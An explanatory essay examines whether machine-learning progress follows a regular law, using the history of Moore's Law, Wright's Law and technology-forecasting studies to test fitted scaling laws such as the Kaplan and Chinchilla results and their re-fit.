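# Does machine-learning progress follow a law like Moore's Law or Metcalfe's Law?

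## What a law of machine-learning progress would have to say

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its results have improved so quickly since the early 2010s that researchers, investors and governments want to forecast them, which would be much easier if progress followed a regular rule. Computing has two famous candidates for such a rule: Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Metcalfe's Law, the claim that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members. Neither is about machine learning, so the question is whether machine learning has a regularity that resembles one of them, and whether anyone could use it to forecast what systems will be able to do in five years.

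In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, as quoted by Shah, Irpan and colleagues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. If that were strictly true, machine-learning progress would follow Moore's Law. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) tests a version of this idea quantitatively, counting human research work as well as hardware. It finds that hardware growth is the dominant factor, but that its role is considerably more nuanced than the usual account suggests.

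### How a model is trained and scored

Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units with a number (a "weight") attached to each connection between units. The weights determine which output the network gives for which input. Training adjusts the weights, and the network with its finished weights is the model. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. For a language model, the task is nearly always to predict the next piece of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the text's actual continuation and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the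 next stage, post-training, developers train the same network further on selected examples, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> of them. People also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves or their speed, which is measured in operations per second. Using a finished model takes compute as well, and Bengio and colleagues note that since the start of 2025 a growing part of the gains has come from post-training and from giving models more computation per question. Pre-training compute alone is therefore a less complete account of a model than it used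 to be.

The most direct score for a model is its loss, the average prediction error on text or other data that it has not seen; lower is better. For language models, the error is usually calculated from the probability that the model assigned to the piece of text that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and one eighth gives 3 bits. Even an ideal reader could not always predict the next word of a newspaper article, so the loss has a minimum above zero. Reducible loss is the part above that minimum, which more compute, more data or better methods can remove.

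Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can answer a chemistry question or repair a piece of software. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of doctoral-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The "rate of progress" usually refers to the best scores at each date, and so to frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. This choice matters because the best scores can rise when a company spends more money, even in a year when nobody discovers anything.

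### Exponential trends, power laws and S-curves

A quantity follows an exponential trend if it grows by the same factor in each equal period of time. Start with 100 and double it every year, and the result is 800 after three years and 102,400 after ten. The time that one doubling takes is the doubling time. Some authors give growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor, and the conversion is simple enough:

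yearly factor = 2<sup>12 / (doubling time in months)</sup>

A quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles about 1.7 times a year (12/7), so it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. One that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 10 a year. After three years, the first has grown by a factor of about 35 and the second by a factor of about 1,000.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
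|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 6x |
| 20 months | 1.5x | 8x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 380x |
| 6 months | 4x | 1,000x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 100,000x |

A power law relates two quantities to each other and does not involve time. Multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.8. If a model with 1 unit of compute has a reducible loss of 1.00, a model with 10 units has 0.80, one with 100 units has 0.64, and one with 1,000 units has 0.51. In symbols this is *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *L* is the reducible loss, *C* the compute, *a* a constant and *b*, in this example, about 0.097. Each step brings the same proportional improvement as the last but takes ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible loss would take nearly 1,300 times the compute.

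An S-curve starts out much like an exponential trend but levels off at a ceiling. If the odds of a correct answer on a benchmark start at 1 to 32 and double every year, the yearly scores are 3%, 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The score almost doubles each year for the first three or four years, and an observer who saw only those years would have decent grounds for calling the trend exponential. Any score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten if it keeps rising, so an observer can't tell from the flattening alone whether the ability behind the score has stopped growing.

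### Three kinds of claim that share the word "law"

Moore's Law describes a trend over time, so a forecaster can use it to predict a quantity at a given date. Economists have since extended the idea beyond chips. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models 53 technologies whose costs tend to fall exponentially, each at its own rate, with random shocks. Its forecasts therefore include a distribution of likely errors. A law of this kind gives planners the dated predictions they want, but it doesn't explain why the quantity changes.

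A scaling law is a fitted relation, usually a power law, between an input (a model's size, data or training compute) and a result (the model's loss). A similar but older relation in manufacturing is Wright's Law, the claim that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) traces it to a hypothesis that Theodore Wright put forward in 1936. If a factory closes for ten years, Wright's Law implies that its unit cost stays the same, whereas a time trend like Moore's Law implies that the cost keeps falling.

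In practice the two are hard to tell apart. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) makes the point that both can hold at once if cumulative production itself grows exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues found this to be so nearly the case in real data that the two laws performed about equally well. The algebra carries over to machine learning. Let compute grow as *C* = *C*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, where *t* is time and *g* the growth rate, and let the reducible loss be *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup> as before. Substitution gives

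*L* = *aC*<sub>0</sub><sup>−*b*</sup>*e*<sup>−*bgt*</sup>

which is an exponential decline over time, at the rate *bg*. With the numbers from the earlier example, tenfold growth in compute each year lowers the reducible loss by 20% a year. If compute growth slows to fourfold, the same power law yields only about 13% a year. The time trend has bent although the scaling law is exactly what it was. So a steady trend in machine learning might be nothing more than a scaling law combined with steadily growing budgets, and whoever extends the trend is making a bet on the budgets as well.

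Metcalfe's Law relates the size of a network to its value to its members. It does not include time, and it predicts value rather than error or cost. To apply it to machine learning, someone would have to decide what counts as a member (perhaps a user or an item of data) and how to measure value. A scaling law does not determine either.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose, then, that someone claims that machine-learning progress follows a law good enough for dated forecasts. The claim needs something like the following argument.

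1. The inputs, compute and data, grow at steady rates.
2. Performance responds to the inputs by a stable rule.
3. Better methods add a steady multiplier.
4. The measure of performance tracks something that matters outside the test.
5. The conditions behind premises 1 to 4 persist.

Conclusion: performance that matters outside the test will go on improving at a rate that one can state in advance.

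A scaling law needs only premise 2. Turning it into a claim about progress over time also requires knowing how the inputs and methods change, and predicting future progress requires assuming that the pattern persists. Premise 4 is why people outside the field would be interested in the law.

Shah and colleagues come close to making this argument. They claim that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven the long-run gains in AI, that all three can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until 2030, and that this growth will continue to bring meaningful gains. (Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance.) They consider the historical claim strongly supported and are less sure that the gains will continue. But "meaningful gains" is a much weaker conclusion than a law requires, since it would remain true if progress ran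 at half its present speed. It is enough for their purpose of planning safety research on the assumption that current methods will keep working.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, estimates that the compute one dollar buys grows 1.5x a year, investment in hardware grows 2.5x, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. This is the growth rate of effective compute, which counts a better method as additional hardware. For a single model, effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. The estimate covers the compute in premise 1 and the multiplier in premise 3, but it is not yet a rate of progress. The paper leaves open whether new capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute,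 and so exponentially, or whether each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, so that growth is linear. The rate of progress therefore depends on premise 2.

Multiplying these growth rates also compounds their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models grows about 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency between 2x and 6x a year, which together give 10x to 30x a year. After five years, the low rate gives a factor of 100,000 and the high rate about 24 million, so two forecasters who accept the same evidence could differ by a factor of more than 200.

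Each premise could turn out to be false, and for quite different reasons.

The growth of inputs (premise 1) may not stay steady, because it requires ever larger sums that investors can decline to pay. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, with $1–10 billion projected for the next generation. Growth has also sped up in the past. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months once deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, took hold.

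Premise 2 is that the rule is stable, but a curve that researchers fitted over one range of compute may not hold beyond it. Even when the loss falls smoothly, particular skills can improve suddenly. For example, models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

The steady multiplier (premise 3) could shrink as the easy improvements run out, or it could hold only for the few tasks on which anyone has measured it. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, an early attempt to measure it, listed the small number of data points among its main limitations and left open whether an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's Law exists.

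Performance on tests may be only loosely linked to performance in the world (premise 4), since benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work. A model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. The length of software task that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months over the six years that Bengio and colleagues cover, but the tasks used to measure this did not involve incomplete information, limited resources or coordination with others.

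Persistence (premise 5) could fail in either direction. A new approach might displace present methods, governments might deliberately slow development, or AI systems might take over enough of the research to speed up progress. Bengio and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, which considers all of them plausible. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. It might also continue rapidly, as growth in transistor counts did under Moore's Law, or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020.

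## Moore's Law and the tests for a technological law

People who hope for a law of machine-learning progress usually have the growth of transistor counts in mind. The engineer Gordon Moore became famous for forecasting this growth, which lasted for decades. But "Moore's Law" refers to several different claims, and some held much better than others.

### What Moore claimed

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon with many electronic components on it, chiefly transistors, which are tiny switches. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued from manufacturing costs. Making a simple chip cost about the same however many components it had, so adding components made each one cheaper. But crowded chips came out defective more often. If *F* is the cost of making one chip, *n* the number of components and *y* the share of chips that work (the yield),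 then

cost per working component = *F* / (*n* × *y*)

Suppose a chip costs $30 to make. With 10 components and a yield of 90%, each working component costs $3.33. With 50 components and a yield of 60%, it costs $1.00, and with 200 components and a yield of 10%, it costs $1.50. The yields are invented, but 50 was Moore's actual estimate in 1965 of the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. That number kept rising as manufacturers learned to avoid defects, and Moore estimated that it was roughly doubling every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, bringing the number to 65,000 by 1975.

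Moore drew his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Thirty years later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that he had simply extended the line for another decade and hadn't expected much precision. The line began with a single transistor in 1959, so doubling every year gave 65,536 by 1975.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth in components per chip into three factors. Since 1959, the area of the most complex chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area, for a combined factor of 640. Annual doubling required about 65,000. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less space between components. He thought designers could get at most another factor of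 four from cleverness. Without further gains from it, he expected growth to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling every two years, which is what most engineers now mean by Moore's Law.

The slowdown came at once. Moore had expected a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep the old rate going until about 1980. Then engineers discovered that particles from the packaging material corrupted the stored data, and the larger versions never reached the market. Moore later admitted that he could have made a better forecast from his own figures. Larger chip area and finer lines alone had accounted for 640-fold growth in 16 years, or a doubling about every 21 months, and he found that this trend came very close to what happened over the next twenty years.

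The quantity being forecast had also changed. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, that Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 forecast was about the most complex chip anyone could make. These can be very different chips. When Moore plotted Intel's products against his curve in 1979, most of them fell below it, some by a factor of 1,000.

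### Transistors, speed, energy and price

People most often misquote Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months. Tuomi quotes Moore's denial that he ever said this, and traces the figure to a colleague at Intel, who combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speed (the number of steps a chip performs per second). The 18-month figure was therefore a claim about performance rather than transistor count, so it needs separate evidence.

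For about thirty years the two went together, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Moore had already noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out the rule that engineers now call Dennard scaling. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor *k*. Its area falls by *k*<sup>2</sup>. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) falls by *k*, and it can switch *k* times as often. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage<sup>2</sup> × switching frequency, so the power changes by

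(1/*k*) × (1/*k*<sup>2</sup>) × *k* = 1/*k*<sup>2</sup>

A transistor's area changes by the same factor as its power, so the power per square millimetre stays constant. If *k* is 1.4, a chip of a given size has about twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and runs on the same power as before. It can therefore do about 2.7 times as much work for the same energy.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Voltages could not keep falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could not run them all faster without overheating it. Clock speeds levelled off, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to build several processor cores on one chip. More cores only help with work that can be divided into parallel parts, such as training neural networks. Forecasts of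 clock speeds based on Moore's Law would have been badly wrong from about 2005, even though transistor counts were still growing.

In the data that Farmer and Lafond collected, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year on average, halving roughly every 17 months. The prices of whole computers are harder to compare over time because a new $1,000 model does more than an old one, so economists adjust them for memory, speed and other features. Tuomi cites one such index for desktop computers, which fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He converts these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months and concludes that prices never halved every 18 months.

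That conversion is mistaken, because a quantity that falls by 18% a year halves in 42 months; 50 months is the doubling time of one that grows by 18% a year. The correct halving times for the two later periods are 20 and 16 months, so at the end of the 1990s this index fell faster than the popular version of the law requires. Tuomi also cites a rival estimate of a 17% annual fall for 1995–2000, which implies a halving time of 45 months. Two careful estimates for nearly the same years therefore give halving times that differ by a factor of almost three, because economists have no agreed way of valuing a better computer.

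### Why the trend held

Part of the explanation is that manufacturers kept learning. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to a 100% yield, and thought higher yields required engineering rather than new science. Fewer defects allowed companies to make larger chips, and better lithography (the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon) allowed them to draw finer lines. By 1995, according to Moore, the contribution from finer lines had stayed on almost the same exponential trend for 35 years. He also stressed that the technology was unusual because making things smaller improved speed, reliability, power use and cost all at once. Engineers in most industries have to give up one of these to gain another.

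Another part is coordination, because a new generation of chips takes years to develop and the companies that build the machines have to know in advance what their customers will need. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), a historical study, describes how predictions made with the law became the basis for production goals, so that meeting the goals seemed to confirm the law. The US industry association published a roadmap of the line widths it expected to reach, and an international group of experts later agreed on a successor. The target was not entirely fixed, however. Tuomi notes that the international roadmap of 2001 defined Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months but assumed a doubling time of three years in its near-term forecasts for microprocessors.

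Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove the industry and credits unusual economic conditions instead. New markets (calculators, personal computers, the internet) repeatedly appeared in time to absorb the additional chips, and new software used up the additional speed. When demand collapsed in the mid-1980s, Intel left the memory business, because keeping up would have meant spending $400 million on new facilities when nobody was making money. The shared target was not enough to make a company invest at a loss. This is still compatible with Mollick's explanation, because suppliers can use a roadmap to plan when to have their machines ready, even if demand for chips determines whether anyone can afford to buy those machines.

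The trend also took more and more research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that doubling the density of chips required more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That means research effort had to double about every ten years. The trend stayed steady because companies kept adding researchers as productivity per researcher fell. If they had kept their research staff constant, chip density would have grown at a slowing rate.

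### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi argues that people misquote Moore, and also that Moore's Law was never valid in any of its common versions. His first objection is that the law is so loose that its supporters can choose data to fit it. They can even choose how to date a chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it became available, or perhaps to 1983, when it sold in the largest numbers. With a doubling every two years, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 11.

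Tuomi's other complaint is that Moore's Law fits the data poorly. He charted the transistor counts of Intel's microprocessors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 family of the 1980s, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Counts then jumped, largely because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. In 1998 one version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because of the added memory.

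Yet the long-run average is close to Moore's figure. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 (by the count Tuomi uses), and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is nearly 19,000 times as many, or a doubling every 24.5 months. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, so a forecaster who applied that rule in 1971 would have predicted the Pentium 4's count only seven or eight months too early. Doubling every 18 months would have given nearly 1.5 billion. Tuomi's evidence counts strongly against the 18-month version and against using the law to plan over five years. It counts much less against the two-year version as a rule for several decades, although that conclusion depends on the late jump from on-chip memory.

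The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in a published reply to Tuomi that exponential growth is the important pattern, whatever the exact doubling time. He proposes a wider "law of accelerating returns", arguing that the computing power a dollar buys has grown exponentially since about 1900 through five successive technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and chips. He expects a new technology to take over whenever one reaches its limits, and he holds that the rate of growth itself increases.

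Farmer and Lafond mention two studies that give Kurzweil some support, because they found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long spans of time. Farmer and Lafond take this as a sign that Moore's Law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. If Kurzweil is right, forecasters can't use a constant doubling time and need to know how the rate changes. His claim is also harder to refute than Moore's, which gave a number and a year, because Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over whenever one fails.

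### Wright's Law and forecasts for other technologies

Wright's Law, which ties unit cost to cumulative production, is a power law. If *c* is the cost of one unit and *x* the cumulative production, then

*c* = *ax*<sup>−*w*</sup>

where *a* and *w* are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*w*</sup>. With *w* = 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling. An early example is Ford's Model T, whose cost followed the law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*.

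If cumulative production grows exponentially at the rate *g*, the same substitution used for compute and loss shows that the cost falls at the constant rate *wg*, as a cost version of Moore's Law predicts. Under the 20% rule, the cost falls by about 11% a year when cumulative production doubles every two years. If sales slow so that doubling takes five years, the cost falls by about 4% a year.

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws, along with several rivals, on the costs of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's Law forecast slightly better than the others. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, at about 2.5% per year, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A later comparison, *How well do experience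 curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's Law. When one law's forecast was far too high or too low, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Data on production therefore add little to a forecast, at least while production keeps growing steadily.

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. This selection flatters the method, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would go on improving. For the remaining 53, most of them chemicals, they assumed that

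*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* the average yearly change and *n* a random shock. In this model the cost does not return to an old trend line after a bad year. It continues from wherever the shock left it, so shocks accumulate and the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches.

They estimated *μ* from *m* = 5 yearly changes at a time and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. If *τ* is the length of the forecast in years, the expected squared error, in units of the technology's own yearly variance, is

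(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from the accumulated shocks. The *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m* term comes from estimating the trend from only a few years of data, so a longer record makes it smaller. With *m* = 5, the typical error of a one-year forecast grows 5 times as large at ten years and about 9 times as large at twenty. The real squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, since good years tend to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every forecast length.

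Over 38 years of data, the cost of transistors fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, with a yearly standard deviation of 0.24. The corrected formula gives a central forecast of a 150-fold fall in ten years, with a 95% range from about 15-fold to about 1,500-fold. The range is this wide even for one of the most dependable trends in the history of technology. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger random shocks, so the speed of a trend doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

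The errors have no consistent direction. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than predicted on forecasts longer than about 11 years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which costs mostly fell faster than experts and both laws predicted.

### Five tests for a law

The history of Moore's Law suggests five questions to put to any proposed law of technological progress:

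1. Is it about a fixed, well-defined quantity?
2. Does that quantity follow a stable rate, or a stable function of some input?
3. Has the law predicted new data, which nobody used to fit it?
4. Does a known mechanism explain it?
5. Are its limits known?

Moore's Law is well defined only in its narrow form, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Anyone can count transistors, but the law also has to specify which chips to count and how to date them. The popular versions about "computing power" do not even specify a unit. Mollick calls Moore's Law a number of different laws that replaced each other as the industry changed. For a time in the early 1980s, engineers treated the curve as a rule about memory chips, because microprocessors fell below it.

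The rate was stable over decades but not over shorter periods. Moore had to halve it after ten years, and the doubling time for Intel's processors varied by more than a factor of two. A forecaster could safely have used the law to predict 20 years ahead, within wide margins, but a forecast for the next three years could have been wrong.

Moore's Law has its best results in prediction. In 1975, the most complex chip that Moore could name had about 32,000 components by his own count, half of the 65,000 he had forecast. On a curve that doubles every year, a factor of two is an error of one year in ten, and the count had grown several hundredfold by then. Tuomi nonetheless calls the forecast wrong because of this gap. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a more formal test, in which researchers fitted the law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and predicted those from 2014 to 2018.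 All of the actual counts fell within the prediction intervals, but the test covered only four years, and wide intervals are easy to satisfy.

The mechanism behind Moore's Law is only partly understood. Dennard scaling explained why smaller transistors were better, and Moore's cost argument explained why companies wanted more of them on a chip. Neither implies a doubling every two years rather than every three. The doubling time depended on how much companies spent and how quickly their engineers learned, so it could have been different even with the same physics.

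Moore's Law was certain to meet physical limits, but the date was hard to predict. In 1995, Moore did not see how conventional optics could produce lines narrower than 0.18 micrometres, and recalled that some people had said the same about 1 micrometre. Manufacturers have since gone far below both. Even a rough estimate of the final physical limit is useful, because at a doubling every two years, a tenfold error moves the end date by less than seven years. But Moore had come to expect that money would run out first. A typical production machine had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and new factories were passing $2 billion. To show that the industry's growth had to slow, he also extended the trend in its revenue, which was about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On that trend, revenue would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and the whole world economy by the middle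 of the century. Chip designers report that progress has been slower than Moore's Law since around 2010. In 2022, Nvidia's chief executive considered the law dead, but Intel's did not.

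## Scaling laws: how error falls with compute and data

The scaling law is the closest thing machine learning has to a law. It predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it rather than from the date. Three large experiments between 2017 and 2022 established it, and the third overturned the main practical advice drawn from the second.

### How researchers found the regularity

Several studies had already reported power laws between error and the amount of training data, according to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested how general the pattern was. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained versions of leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on random portions of a dataset, each about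 twice as large as the last. For each portion, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-back examples. The project used about 50 years of processor time.

In all four fields, error followed a power law in the number of examples once a model had enough of them to do better than guessing, but the exponents differed widely. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the exponents.

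| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Error removed by 10x data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: right answer not in the top five guesses | 0.49 | 67% | 4x |
| Images: first guess wrong | 0.31 | 51% | 9x |
| Speech: wrong characters | 0.30 | 50% | 10x |
| Translation: wrong word pieces | 0.13 | 26% | 220x |
| Predicting the next character: loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600x |
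| Predicting the next word: loss | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000x |

The two image rows come from the same models and pictures but use different scoring rules, so the choice of scoring rule also changes the apparent rate of progress. Changing the model's design mattered less than one might expect, since two quite different designs for predicting words had nearly identical exponents. A better training procedure for the character models lowered the error by about 5% at every data size but did not make the curve steeper.

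In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) focused on Transformer language models, the design behind most current ones. Their models ranged from 768 parameters (weights) to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. They fitted a separate power law for how the loss fell with each input, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. Ten times as much compute therefore lowered the loss by 11%, and this relation held over eight powers of ten of compute. At a given size, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss.

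Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement to the schedule for adjusting a model's weights. Developers usually make the adjustments smaller over a run, and a model does best when this reduction ends just as the training data runs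 out. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they were.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

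### The formula and the best split of a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their training runs in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*L* is the total loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to the data. *E* is the minimum loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> is the extra loss from its limited training. These two terms together are the reducible loss.

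The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, with the loss measured in natural logarithms instead of bits. An *E* of 1.69 means that the ideal predictor would give the actual next token a probability of about 18%, on a geometric average. The formula gives a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25 for Gopher, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on.

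Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to change the weights. So *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is training compute, and with *C* fixed a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% less text. That lowers the size term by *α*% and raises the data term by *β*%. The best split is where the two changes cancel:

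*α* × *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> = *β* × *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) and solving gives

*N* ∝ *C*<sup>*β*/(*α*+*β*)</sup> and *D* ∝ *C*<sup>*α*/(*α*+*β*)</sup>

If *α* and *β* are equal, both grow with the square root of compute. Putting these back into the formula shows that both terms shrink at the same rate, so that

reducible loss ∝ *C*<sup>−*αβ*/(*α*+*β*)</sup>

With the published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.154</sup> ≈ 0.70, a reduction of about 30%.

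Halving the size term requires doubling the model's size 1/0.34 = 2.9 times, and halving the data term requires doubling the data 1/0.28 = 3.6 times. Compute is proportional to the product of model size and data, so halving both terms requires doubling compute 6.5 times, a factor of about 91.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but few developers now follow it exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. These models have a higher loss than the formula's optimum for the same training compute.

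### How much the answer depends on the fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the constants. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because *β* had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. This early stop also explains the team's small margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have needed some 600,000 training runs.

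Their own fit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366. The combined exponent rises to 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 91. The new fit also implies a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the results of the original paper's other two methods and to the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The original constants imply about 70.

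The two fits look similar near Chinchilla's scale and diverge beyond it. This table assumes the best split under each.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Reducible loss, published constants | Whole loss | Reducible loss, re-fit | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.93 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.10 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.07 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.77 | 0.05 | 1.86 |

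The published constants predict a loss of 1.77 at 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, but under the re-fit, no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.82. The two fits therefore disagree about both how much reducible loss there is and how fast it falls. The re-fit is the better guide because it matches the data more closely, but its constants are also uncertain. The standard error of *B*, for example, is more than half its value.

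### From compute to calendar time

If compute grows 5x a year, roughly the recent rate for the largest models, the fitted exponents imply that the reducible loss is multiplied by 5<sup>−0.154</sup> = 0.78 each year. This loss shrinks by about 22% a year and halves every 2.8 years. With the re-fit, it shrinks by 25% a year and halves every 2.4 years.

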